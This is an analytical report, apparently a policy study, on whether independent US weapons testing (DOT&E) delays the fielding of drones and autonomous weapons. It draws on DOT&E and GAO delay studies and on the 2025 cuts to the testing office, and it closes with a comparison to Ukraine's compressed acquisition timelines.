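Regime type is an unreliable proxy for the independence of weapons testing. An elected parliament can demand bad news about weapons and publish it, but a democracy may still leave its trials to the manufacturer, and an autocracy may run excellent test ranges and keep the results secret. The effect of regime type also changes over time. In the drone studies, it had no effect on the spread of armed drones until 2010 and a large effect afterwards, because the suppliers changed. Turkey has since overtaken China as the largest supplier, so the effect may have changed again.

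National income roughly indicates whether a country can afford ranges, instruments and engineers for testing, but it also indicates whether the country can afford the weapons. If rich countries field more autonomous systems, the reason could be Horowitz's financial intensity rather than testing capacity. Technological capacity is a little better as a proxy because it tracks the skills that testing needs, but a country's good engineers may all work for the firms that sell the drones.

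Research spending as a share of the military budget is an imperfect measure of testing strength. Horowitz treats experimentation as a sign of organizational capital, which seems to support using it, but the Pentagon reports research, development, testing and evaluation under one budget heading. A US programme that spent heavily on design and cut its trials would therefore look like a strong tester. None of these measures captures the authority to stop a weapon or how quickly engineers learn of a fault.

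A better dataset would score countries separately on capacity, independence, authority and speed of feedback, year by year, and record the dates of first use, approval and a working fleet for each weapon. Someone could build it, but the statistical tests would still be weak. By a common rule of thumb, a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome needs about ten positive cases for every variable in it. The 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019 would support roughly two variables, so a model that included threat and regime type would have no room for testing. Counting individual weapons would give a larger sample, but weapons from the same country share the same testers, so they would add less information than their number suggests.

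The cross-national evidence therefore gives some support to the bypass prediction for first use, especially among countries that import cheap drones. It does almost nothing to settle the disagreement about working fleets. Comparing weapons within one country partly solves this problem, because the government, the budget process and the testing office stay roughly the same.

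## Does testing delay weapons? US programme records

Outsiders can study what delayed individual US weapons programmes because the United States publishes official briefings on more than a hundred of them that compare the planned schedule with the actual one and give reasons for the gap. These records are good evidence about how a testing office affects a schedule, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle software that learns, because few of the programmes are autonomous weapons.

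Congress created DOT&E in 1983. Until then the services had tested the weapons they wanted to buy and reported the results themselves, and many members of Congress had stopped trusting the reports. The new director worked for the Secretary of Defense, outside the services. The law also requires DOT&E to approve the test plan before a programme under its oversight can begin operational testing, so the office can in principle delay a weapon before that testing starts.

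People who buy weapons have complained for decades that testing causes delays. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel on acquisition law concluded that DOT&E hindered reform by adding unnecessary oversight, demanding too much detail in reports and limiting the services' freedom to design their own tests. The complaint is reasonable on its face, because programmes pay most of the cost of their own operational tests, which come late, when little development money is left. Changing the tests after production has started can also delay it.

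### Three studies of late programmes

In 2011 the Pentagon's acquisition chief asked a team to find out whether testing was adding needless requirements, cost and time. DOT&E ran its own review at the same time. Michael Gilmore, then DOT&E's director, reported both results in *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* (2011).

His staff examined 67 major programmes that had slipped badly, gone far over budget, or both. They sorted the causes into five groups: manufacturing and development problems, funding and scheduling problems, faults found in developmental testing, faults found in operational testing, and trouble in running a test, such as a missing target or a busy range. Testing had exposed performance faults in 56 programmes. Trouble in running tests had contributed in eight programmes and was the sole cause in only one, an Army battlefield computer network called FBCB2.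 It lost a year because the unit due to test it had deployed.

The acquisition chief's team found no significant evidence that testers typically impose unplanned requirements, cost or delay on programmes. This finding carries some weight because the team worked for the side that usually complains about testing. But the team relied on interviews with senior officials, some of whom ran testing.

DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) covered more programmes. Of the 320 on its oversight list that April, the office selected the 115 that had slipped by at least six months and had a full-rate production decision dated after 2000. Their delays ran to as long as 15 years. The tables in a draft update for 2017, DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), add up to 134 programmes.

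| What contributed to the delay | 2011 study | 2014 study | 2017 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes examined | 67 | 115 | 134 |
| Performance fault found in testing | 56 (84%) | 87 (76%) | 102 (76%) |
| Funding, scheduling or management | — | 72 (63%) | 88 (66%) |
| Manufacturing, software or integration | — | 61 (53%) | 73 (54%) |
| Trouble in running the test | 8 (12%) | 26 (23%) | 33 (25%) |

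Most programmes had more than one cause of delay, so the columns add up to more than the number of programmes. The samples also overlap heavily. They are effectively one study that DOT&E extended twice, so their agreement shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

In the 2014 study, developmental testing found faults in 70 programmes and operational testing found them in 49. Only 17 of those 49 had shown no faults in developmental testing. A military without an independent testing office would still run some engineering tests and probably find many of the same faults. But a manufacturer may test more carefully if it knows that someone else will test afterwards.

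Problems running tests affected 16 of the Navy's 43 programmes in the 2014 study. These were mostly shortages, often because a ship, a target or the system itself wasn't available. In one case, the Navy cancelled a test of a mine-detecting sensor that flies on a drone helicopter because a rocket exploded on a launch pad at Wallops Island and damaged both of the available drones.

Operational testing is also a small part of the cost of large programmes. Gilmore reviewed 78 of them and found that it averaged 0.65% of total acquisition cost, with only seven programmes needing more than 1.5%. The share rises when the programme is small or when testing uses up the weapon, and both are true of small attack drones. A military that buys 1,000 such drones and expends 22 in the most modest reliability test described earlier uses up 2.2% of its purchase, not counting the cost of test ranges and engineers.

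### What the counts leave open

DOT&E said in a 2014 briefing that "a common misperception is that testing causes program delays." It attributed the delays to faults that testing reveals. The office had an interest in that conclusion. Inside Defense, a trade publication, noted that the briefing could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence.

DOT&E also decided what counted as a cause of delay. In 2011 Gilmore named FBCB2 as the only programme that a test alone had delayed. By 2014 the office had listed a second cause for that delay, which allowed it to report that every programme with problems running its tests also had some other problem. The 2017 tables contain one exception, a target drone called the QF-16. Its production decision slipped by 13 months because the test range's control software was failing and an accident with another type of drone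 had closed the runway.

A more serious problem is that the sample contains only late programmes. If testers also found faults in three-quarters of the programmes that ran on time, then programmes with faults would be no more likely to run late than programmes without them. DOT&E didn't publish the figure for on-time programmes. It also didn't compare programmes that faced independent testing with similar ones that didn't, which is the most relevant comparison for militaries with weak testing institutions.

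The tables also record whether a cause was present, but not how many months of delay it caused. The F-22 fighter's full-rate production decision slipped by seven years, and DOT&E lists funding, manufacturing and faults found in testing as causes. It attributes 32 months of production slippage to budget changes but doesn't break down the rest. So "87 of 115" can't be converted into a share of the lost time.

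When a delay follows a test, it may come from fixing faults the test found. Seven of the first 14 shots in operational testing of the AIM-9X Block II, an air-to-air missile, failed, four of them partly because of faulty inertial measurement units, the sensors that track a missile's own motion. The testers stopped, and the manufacturer changed how it made the units and rewrote the guidance software. In a second round, 15 of 19 shots succeeded. The full-rate production decision came more than a year late.

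The test did delay the missile, since the decision would probably have come on time without it. But the military would then have approved a weapon that had just failed in half its shots, and pilots would have had to find out why. Programme managers who complain about testing are mostly talking about the date of approval, while DOT&E is talking about the date when the weapon works, so both can be right. The samples are small enough for luck to explain part of the improvement, though the sensor fault was real and the manufacturer fixed it.

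### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has no testing office to defend. For *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), it asked the services' buying and testing officials which programmes had had serious disputes with DOT&E. They named 42 of the 454 programmes DOT&E oversaw between 2010 and 2014. DOT&E also rarely rejected test documents, approving 620 over those years and turning down 14, some of which it approved after changes.

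GAO then studied ten of the worst disputes. It judged that DOT&E had raised valid concerns in all ten, and that most had cost the programme little money or time, but three were expensive. In one, DOT&E wanted the Navy to fit a new destroyer's radar and combat system to an unmanned ship and fire missiles at it, because the test would be too dangerous with a crew aboard. That would have cost $320 million to $470 million, although DOT&E thought the Navy could recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment. Settling another dispute, over the F-35 fighter, also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

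The third dispute was about when to test the Navy's new aircraft carrier, the *Gerald R. Ford*. DOT&E wanted the Navy to set off an explosive charge in the water near the ship before it first deployed. GAO reported that this could delay deployment by one to six months. The Navy had wanted to test the next ship of the class instead, which would have put off the discovery of any weakness by five to seven years. The Navy later offered to test the *Ford* after its first deployment, but DOT&E still objected because the crew would by then have sailed in a ship with unknown faults. Both positions were reasonable. The Navy was already short of carriers, and testing first could keep the *Ford* out of service longer even if it revealed a fault.

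GAO's evidence is better than DOT&E's because the people with complaints chose the cases. It still misses some of the burden, because a programme office that accepts an extra month of tests without arguing never appears among the 42. Some officials also complained about slow approvals and about senior DOT&E staff rejecting plans that junior staff had accepted. GAO also described a bias in the other direction, in which managers may put off a difficult test to protect the schedule or because a bad result could raise doubts about the whole programme.

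Independent testing in the United States seems to add modest delays to most programmes through paperwork and shortages, and long delays to a few when it finds serious faults. The evidence here doesn't support the claim that testers are a main cause of the Pentagon's slowness, or show that testing saves time overall.

### Buying without approval

The most common measure of delay in the DOT&E studies is the date of the full-rate production decision, when officials approve building at full speed. A military can field large numbers of weapons without that approval.

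The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, is the clearest case. After its operational test, DOT&E and the Air Force's own testers reported that it didn't meet all of its key requirements, and the Air Force redesigned it. By 2014 the decision on full-rate production had slipped by more than seven years, but the Air Force bought a new batch nearly every year from 2004. It eventually replaced the decision with a progress review, because it would have bought almost all of the aircraft before the decision could be made. DOT&E lists this as a delay of more than eight years, but it didn't slow deliveries.

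Low-rate production allowed the Air Force to do this. US law lets a programme build a limited number of weapons before operational testing ends, partly to give testers production models to test. If the full-rate decision slips, the service can keep placing small orders. The Army did so with the Shadow, a reconnaissance drone. Two Shadows crashed in the first two days of operational testing in 2001, and two more crashed after testing resumed. The programme manager asked to downgrade the trial to a limited one, and the Army bought five more systems at the low rate to keep the production line busy. The Shadow went through a second test in May 2002 and won full-rate approval that September, a year late.

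Sometimes the low-rate purchase becomes the whole fleet. The Army bought 138 Stryker Mobile Gun Systems, armoured vehicles with a 105 mm cannon, and never approved full-rate production. It has also bought Patriot missiles in two-year batches while the full-rate decision for that system slipped by at least 17 years. The Navy used another method with two helicopter-borne systems for finding and destroying sea mines. It declared both operational in the 2017 fiscal year, despite known shortcomings and before they had finished operational testing.

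As recently as April 2026, the Air Force approved production of the T-7 training jet even though most of its developmental testing won't finish until April 2028, according to GAO findings reported in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026).

The Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, went into use even further ahead of its test results. It had flown reconnaissance missions over the Balkans since 1995. In October 2001 DOT&E reported that it was neither operationally effective nor suitable, because it located targets poorly and even rain limited its operations. That same month, armed Predators began flying combat missions over Afghanistan. The operational test had covered the reconnaissance version, and the Air Force had fired its first missile from a Predator only that February. Commanders wanted a drone that could watch a place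 for many hours and then strike, and they had nothing better.

These cases fit the bypass prediction from adoption-capacity theory quite well, and they happened in a country with one of the most independent testing offices anywhere. Testing was still useful despite the bypass. The Air Force redesigned the Reaper because of what the testers found, even as it kept buying the old version. In practice, DOT&E served less as a control on purchases than as a source of information that the Air Force could act on in its own time.

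With this approach, faults can emerge after an aircraft is built, and the service may then have to refit it or live with the fault. DOT&E wrote in its 2017 update that the F-35 programme's emphasis on production had created a culture of suppressing or denying problems and delays. DOT&E is a testing office that had often fought with the programme, but its criticism points to a real danger. Once a service has bought hundreds of aircraft, a bad test result becomes awkward for everyone who approved the purchase.

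### When early use delays the test

Weapons in the field compete with tests for aircraft, spare parts and people. For example, the Air Force sent the first version of the Global Hawk, a high-altitude reconnaissance drone, on operational missions and gave that work priority over developing and testing later versions, without adding staff or money. The schedule left no time to fix faults. Between July 2008 and May 2009, the test team aborted more than 20% of its events in the air because of poor reliability, and almost every problem delayed operational testing further.

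The Navy also deployed the MQ-8B, the first model of its ship-based Fire Scout drone helicopter, without completing its operational test. In developmental testing the MQ-8B went about 15 hours between serious failures, when the Navy required at least 30. It also gave a false alarm about every 48 minutes. The programme had planned four major software versions and had reached nine by 2011. The Navy nevertheless sent the drone to Afghanistan from 2011 to 2014 and kept it almost continuously on ships off the Horn of Africa. The deployed drones got spare parts first, which helped delay the operational test again. The Navy eventually cancelled the test and gave up on full-rate production of the MQ-8B.

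The Navy had already turned to a larger model, the MQ-8C, which it ordered in 2012. By the end of 2016, the programme's full-rate production decision was more than ten years late, and the new model had completed only a partial trial on land. The Navy had chosen a new class of small warships as the drone's main base, and the ships weren't available often enough for testing. It cleared the MQ-8C for operations in 2019, seven years after ordering it, and retired it in 2024.

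The Reaper and the MQ-8B Fire Scout both reached the field without full-rate approval, and both had trouble in tests, but only the Reaper became a large working fleet. Commanders kept asking for more Reapers, so there was always money to buy and improve them. The Fire Scout depended on ships that were late themselves, and the Navy cut the number it planned to buy. How strictly each drone was tested probably had little to do with the difference. Testing can show that a drone fails every 15 hours, but the repair still depends on someone wanting the drone enough to pay for it.

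Users can also reject a weapon that reaches them too soon. The Spider is a set of anti-personnel munitions that soldiers control over a network. Developmental testing covered its technical requirements but not whether soldiers could operate it, and operational testing showed that they couldn't. In March 2009 testers rated it neither effective nor suitable. The Army still issued 66 that year under an urgent release, and received reports of only limited use. After better training and new software, the Spider passed in November 2012. The urgent release brought first use forward by about three years but didn't produce a working fleet any sooner.

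Poor testing early in development can also cause long delays. The Remote Minehunting System was a semi-submersible drone that towed a sonar to find mines. The Navy first required it to run for 150 hours between serious failures. After a large cost overrun, officials cut the requirement to 75 hours and applied it to only part of the system. In trials from a ship in 2015, it managed fewer than 20 hours. The Navy cancelled the programme in 2016, when full-rate production was nearly 12 years late. It concluded that figures from tests on shore had made the drone look more mature than it was and had helped send it to sea too early.

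DOT&E uses cases like the minehunter to argue for realistic tests much earlier. Its director's report cited $58 billion that the Pentagon had spent over two decades on programmes it later cancelled. Better testing wouldn't have saved all of that money, since an Army review blamed its own cancelled programmes on unlimited requirements, weak comparisons of alternatives and a shrinking staff of experts. But a few weeks of trials at sea could have exposed the minehunter's failure years earlier.

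## What happened after the Pentagon cut its testing office in 2025

American programme records show how weapons fared under an independent tester, but not how the same weapons would have fared without one. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, to give up most of its civilian staff, which created something closer to an experiment. If the office had been holding weapons back, the Pentagon should have fielded them faster afterwards. It did send at least one new attack drone into combat within a year. But in the same period the Pentagon also rewrote its buying rules and committed about a billion dollars to small drones, and the United States went to war with Iran, any of which could also have sped up fielding.

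### The order and the reasons for it

Hegseth wrote in a memo of 27 May, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office that did not support "operational agility" and made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. The order rests on the same reasoning as the veto prediction. It cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). It also ended contractor support within seven days.

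Hegseth expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year, slightly less than the lowest cost estimate for the disputed destroyer test that GAO examined in 2015. In an August 2026 letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), members of the House and Senate armed services committees asked who had produced the savings figure and what analysis the order was based on. They wrote that the Pentagon had not yet provided any analysis.

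*Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that the law requires DOT&E to oversee programmes above a certain cost and any that the secretary designates as major. The director can add others. If the office drops its non-statutory work, it will still oversee bombers and aircraft carriers but will have little time for cheap attack drones.

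### How big the cut was

Published accounts start from four different staffing figures, so the cut looks larger in some than in others.

| Civilians before the cut | What the figure counts | Reduction to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | Posts the office had authority to fill | 76% |
| 106 | Those posts with someone in them | 72% |
| 89 | Posts in GAO's breakdown by area of work | 66% |
| 82 | Civilians on the staff, in press reports from May 2025 | 63% |

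The two highest figures come from GAO's 2026 review of the reorganisation, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The 89 is the sum of a table in that review, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which also describes its entries as authorised posts. The 37 posts missing from the table may have belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished, one for networks, space and missile defence and the other for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The figure of 82 is harder to reconcile with 106, since both seem to count people in the office at about the same time. Early reports of a cut of "more than 50%" included military staff, and on that basis the office went from 94 people to 46.

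DOT&E has since recovered a little, from 30 civilian posts in June 2025 to 45 in January 2026, according to GAO. Six of the 15 regained posts went to space and strategic warfare and four to cyber assessment. The land and expeditionary warfare group had 19 posts before the order, four just after it and five by January.

DOT&E also cut the list of programmes it oversees from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. The list had 237 entries in 2021, 243 in 2022 and 266 in 2023. Staff shortages don't explain every removal. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) lists other reasons that GAO found, including finished tests, cancelled programmes, mergers, and DOT&E's judgement that a programme no longer needed watching.

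POGO's figures, a fall from 251 to 152, count only the programmes that DOT&E had marked for operational testing. Some weapons, including the Army's new XM7 rifle, remain on DOT&E's list only for live-fire testing, which measures how well they kill or survive. DOT&E dropped the XM7 from the operational testing list soon after reporting that the rifle with its computerised sight had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

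By GAO's count of posts, the office had about three listed programmes per post before the cut and nearly six just after it. With 45 posts and the same 173 programmes, the ratio is just under four. Some of these posts are administrative, so there are more programmes per tester.

### What the remaining testers lost

The audit behind these numbers ran from January to June 2026. GAO interviewed DOT&E's action officers, the staff who assess individual weapons, and reports that they had received more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. The officers said the loss of expertise made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. One of the gaps was in electronic warfare, which is serious for drone testing because jamming is one of the main ways to defeat drones.

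Some of the damage came from the way the Pentagon carried out the order. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, managed the raw test data under contract. When that work stopped, officers lost access to the data for about two months, just as they were taking over their former colleagues' programmes. They also had fewer secure rooms for working on classified weapons.

The order mainly reduced the office's capacity, but it probably also weakened its authority. DOT&E is still legally independent, since its director reports to the secretary and to Congress. But its deputy directors used to hold a civilian rank roughly equal to a two-star general's, which helped them in arguments with the services, and less senior staff now do those jobs. Because the director has few formal powers to stop a weapon, the office relies on persuasion, and a general can more easily ignore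 a junior official.

The cut could slow the fielding of large programmes, because they must still wait for testing but there are fewer people to find faults. The law still requires operational testing before full-rate production, and DOT&E still has to approve the test plans. In the earlier model, the invented missile's six-month test had to catch at least 62.5% of serious faults to save more time than it took. A full staff that caught 80% would save time overall, but a smaller staff that caught only half would cause a net delay. Nobody has measured how DOT&E's detection rate changed, so this example shows only how a cut could backfire.

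GAO found no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that the smaller office had missed, but a fault missed in 2025 may take years to show up in combat. GAO's evidence on risk is mostly testimony from officers whose colleagues had just lost their jobs. That may have biased them, but they are also the people best placed to notice gaps in testing.

### The route around operational testing

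The officers also worried about the middle tier of acquisition, a route Congress created in fiscal 2016 for weapons that a service expects to prototype or field within about five years. Programmes on this route skip many of the usual steps, and the law doesn't explicitly place them under DOT&E's oversight. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110.

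Action officers told GAO that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but GAO did not report that any service had used it for that purpose. Without a comparable number from before May 2025, the figure of 15 in 110 does not show an effect of the cut. The middle tier was already available when DOT&E was at full size, and it is another way to bypass testing, as the Reaper and the Fire Scout did through low-rate production.

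A separate GAO audit in December 2025 found that Pentagon policies for the middle tier and for major programmes largely left out practices that help companies develop products quickly, such as bringing testers in early, testing in repeated rounds and collecting users' opinions along the way. The rules for software and for urgent purchases included more of these practices. Bringing testers in earlier would probably save more time than removing them.

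Outsiders will now find it harder to measure any of this. By 31 July 2026, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office, all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Much of the public evidence on American weapons' faults comes from those reports.

### A review that no weapon had needed

Bodies other than DOT&E could also hold up an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon has had a separate policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic developmental and operational testing against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and testers have to look for unexpected behaviour. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request the operator's input. If its software changes later, the Pentagon has to test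 it again. DOT&E is responsible for judging whether the autonomous weapons it oversees meet these standards, so a shorter oversight list also weakens the directive.

The directive also requires a senior review. Officials including the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some human-supervised defensive systems, such as guns that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

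When the 2023 version came out, Breaking Defense reported that it had grown from 15 pages to 24 without adding major new limits. The article also repeated a 2019 Pentagon statement that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review, though reviews may have happened since. If no programme has faced the review, it can't have directly delayed one.

The old directive may have discouraged people from proposing autonomous weapons. Writing in Lawfare in March 2023, Lauren Kahn noted that some Pentagon leaders had treated it as a barrier to developing autonomous systems at all. Programme records don't show this kind of delay, because a weapon that nobody proposes has no programme. A manufacturer could also avoid the directive's review by leaving the choice of each target to a person, so the policy may have affected designs more than schedules.

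On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Defining Autonomy* that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. CSIS also wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole chain of software that finds and attacks targets. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, NSPM-11 also directed security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions.

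The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a revised directive by early December, though it may have one it hasn't released. The 2023 text is therefore still the public rule, and what the revision would change is unknown. The revision can't explain why weapons reached the field before the summer.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Michael Horowitz, who developed adoption-capacity theory and later worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, said the revision didn't worry him much because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. The Senate's draft defence bill is more cautious and would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress.

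### Which drones arrived, and when

Three American drone efforts overlap with the cut. They differ in how much of their history came after May 2025.

Replicator, the Pentagon's drone-buying effort, started in August 2023, when DOT&E was at full size. It went from concept to contract in as little as 110 days and aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to counter China. In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) warned that the programme faced immense technical and personnel challenges. By the deadline in August 2025, the Pentagon had delivered hundreds. The cut to DOT&E came only three months before the deadline, so it can have had little effect on that result.

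Press accounts of Replicator's shortfall mostly described unreliable drones, slow production, and trouble finding software that could control different makers' drones together. A smaller DOT&E would not have fixed these problems, even though Replicator could be read as a case of slow fielding under a strong testing office. Fast contracting was also a poor guide to how many working drones the military would have.

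The Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) went from contract to combat in roughly seven months. It is a one-way attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed, with a reported price of about $35,000. The Pentagon contracted for it in the summer of 2025, after the cut. US Central Command announced its first squadron in December, and American forces used the drone in combat against Iran at the end of February 2026.

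The armed Predator was about as quick, going from its first test missile to combat missions in eight months in 2001. Both drones had a head start, because the Predator was already flying and the maker of LUCAS had already built a target drone that imitated the Shahed. Seven months is fast for LUCAS, but the Pentagon had moved about as fast before it cut its testing office.

LUCAS is also weak evidence about autonomous weapons. According to public descriptions, people choose its targets, which would make it semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review. Its date of first use also doesn't show how often it hit its target. The Switchblade, an earlier American attack drone, also reached troops quickly, but its smaller model later disappointed units in Ukraine.

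Drone Dominance comes closest to measuring the size of a fleet. Hegseth launched it in July 2025 with a memo that let commanders in the field buy and test small drones themselves. A purchasing programme of about $1 billion followed that aimed to buy tens of thousands of drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027, most of them small attack drones with a human pilot. These figures are targets for orders, and they don't show how many working drones units have received or whether soldiers have learned to use them.

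Drone Dominance includes trials in which manufacturers compete and soldiers fly the drones. The results help decide who gets orders, and manufacturers get quick feedback from users. The trials are not independent, because the organisation that needs to hit the purchasing target also judges the drones. Brief trials can show that a drone is easy to fly and usually hits a stationary vehicle, but they are unlikely to expose a fault that appears in one flight in a hundred.

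### Other changes that could explain the speed

Within eighteen months of cutting DOT&E, the Pentagon made or faced many other changes that could have affected how quickly it fielded weapons.

| When | Change | Speed it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Cut to DOT&E | Approval of large programmes |
| July 2025 | Drone Dominance | First use and fleet size of small drones |
| November 2025 | Overhaul of weapons buying | Contracts and approval |
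| January 2026 | AI strategy | Updates to AI software |
| February 2026 | War with Iran | First use in combat |
| June 2026 | One manager for unmanned systems; NSPM-11 | Contracts; approval of autonomous weapons |
| September to November 2026 | Counter-drone memos; planned drone command | Approval of counter-drone systems; fleet size |

The effect of money is easiest to see in the Drone Dominance program. A manufacturer that expects orders for tens of thousands of drones can build a production line before it has a contract, regardless of what happens at the testing office.

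The war matters most for LUCAS. A drone can be used in combat only if there is a war, and urgency makes commanders accept weapons they would otherwise send back. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with the help of the Maven targeting software. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that image recognition had raised the number of targets the system could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude model raised it to 5,000. These gains came from software that helps people choose targets, while Steckler found that drones still needed a great deal of help from their pilots.

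The Pentagon also reformed its whole procurement system. In November 2025 Hegseth said at the National War College that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", and he replaced the officials who ran groups of weapons programmes with new ones who had broader portfolios. In its *2025 Annual Report*, the testing office (DOT&E) describes itself as a supporter of this overhaul. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 Hegseth created a manager for all unmanned systems, offensive and defensive. Putting one person in charge could speed up purchases even if the testing office were stronger.

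The January 2026 AI strategy called for an "AI-first" force and set a goal of giving troops the newest commercial models within 30 days of release. That target covers model updates and leaves little time to test them first. The Pentagon also began to insist that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March it took actions against Anthropic that Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls coercive. Anthropic had refused to remove contract safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A supplier's contract terms can also keep software out of a weapon, and cutting a testing office does not remove those terms.

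Sixteen months after the cut to DOT&E, the Pentagon was still complaining about long waits, and its autumn 2026 memos on counter-drone weapons suggest it thought the remaining delays were mostly in other offices. In a memo of 28 September, Hegseth ordered officials to treat slow handling of counter-drone requests as an operational risk. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes the memo's targets as radio-frequency permissions, safety reviews and the authorisation that software needs to run on military networks. Offices other than DOT&E handle most of these approvals. For systems that had already passed tests, Hegseth wanted to cut the software authorisation from months to days or weeks.

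A corrected memo of 5 November went further, requiring officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The published account describes no matching requirement for someone who approves a faulty jammer. This will probably speed up formal approval and make reviewers more reluctant to refuse. The task force is also to collect technical data and hazard assessments in one place, so that one base's safety review can draw on another's. That could help without discouraging refusals.

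On 30 September, Hegseth announced a larger change, a proposed command that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts together under a four-star officer (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The planners want it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They need legislation from Congress, although according to their memo Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if it doesn't come. The command could become a large, experienced user that demands good test data. It could also end up buying drones, judging them and fighting with them, with nobody outside it checking the results. The milestones reported so far cover personnel, legal authorities and the choice of a commander.

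A fairer test of the cut would compare programmes that DOT&E dropped from its list with similar ones that it kept, to see which reached units sooner in working order. The money, the war and the new buying rules would affect both groups, so their effects would partly cancel out. But DOT&E didn't choose which programmes to drop at random, and some had already finished testing, so they would look fast in any comparison. Large weapons also take years to get from a test plan to full production, so eighteen months is too short to show much.

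### How much delay there was to remove

Steckler, a research scholar at GovAI and a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities about what slows military AI, using autonomous drones as the main example. The report sorts the obstacles into eight overlapping groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial weakness, testing requirements, integration with other systems, and oversight.

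Steckler doesn't estimate how many months each obstacle adds, so we can't attribute an eighth of the delay, or any other share, to testing. But several of the other obstacles would remain even without testing. Object-recognition programs that fit on a drone's small computer perform about 30% worse than the laboratory versions. Drones that combine images with reasoning take far too long to make decisions in battle. American manufacturers don't yet have replacements for many Chinese components. The Army can also be slow to change, and took twelve years to replace its physical fitness test.

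In its studies of late programmes, DOT&E blamed faults in the weapons far more often than trouble in running the tests. A smaller office might reduce delays from running tests if the Pentagon also drops some tests, but it wouldn't fix faults in the weapons and could miss some of them.

Steckler recommends modernising the testing system instead of gutting it, with better test environments, attacks on the software to find its weaknesses, and clear minimum requirements. The report warns that careless cuts could discourage adoption, because troops' trust will limit how widely they use AI. Like the "speed of trust" argument, this warning rests on experience and interviews. Checking it would require data on how soldiers used drones bought after the cut.

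Whether a shorter test saves time also depends on what else happens while it runs. Suppose a new drone needs six months of software work, nine months to find a supplier of non-Chinese motors, four months of operational testing and five months to train the first units. If each step waits for the one before, the drone takes 24 months, and removing the test saves four months, or 17%. If the test runs during the search for motors, the drone takes 20 months with or without the test. Halving the search would save four and a half months under either schedule.

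## Ukraine and Russia: fielding first and learning in combat

Ukraine has removed more of the checks between a drone's maker and its users than the Pentagon has. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, a new weapon typically spent one to two years in testing and approval. A drone can now get through in about two weeks, and soldiers find many of its faults in combat. But Ukraine's speed is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons than it seems, because the war transformed the country's weapons industry, budget and tolerance for risk at the same time, and a person still steers nearly all of the drones.

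### Where the years went

Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, collected typical times for each stage of a weapon's development in CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*.

| Stage | Before 2022 | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | 3–6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Concept and prototype | 3–20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
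| Testing and approval | 1–2 years | 2 weeks to 3 months |
| Contract | 6–12 months | 1–6 months |
| Production and delivery | 2–5 years | 3–12 months |

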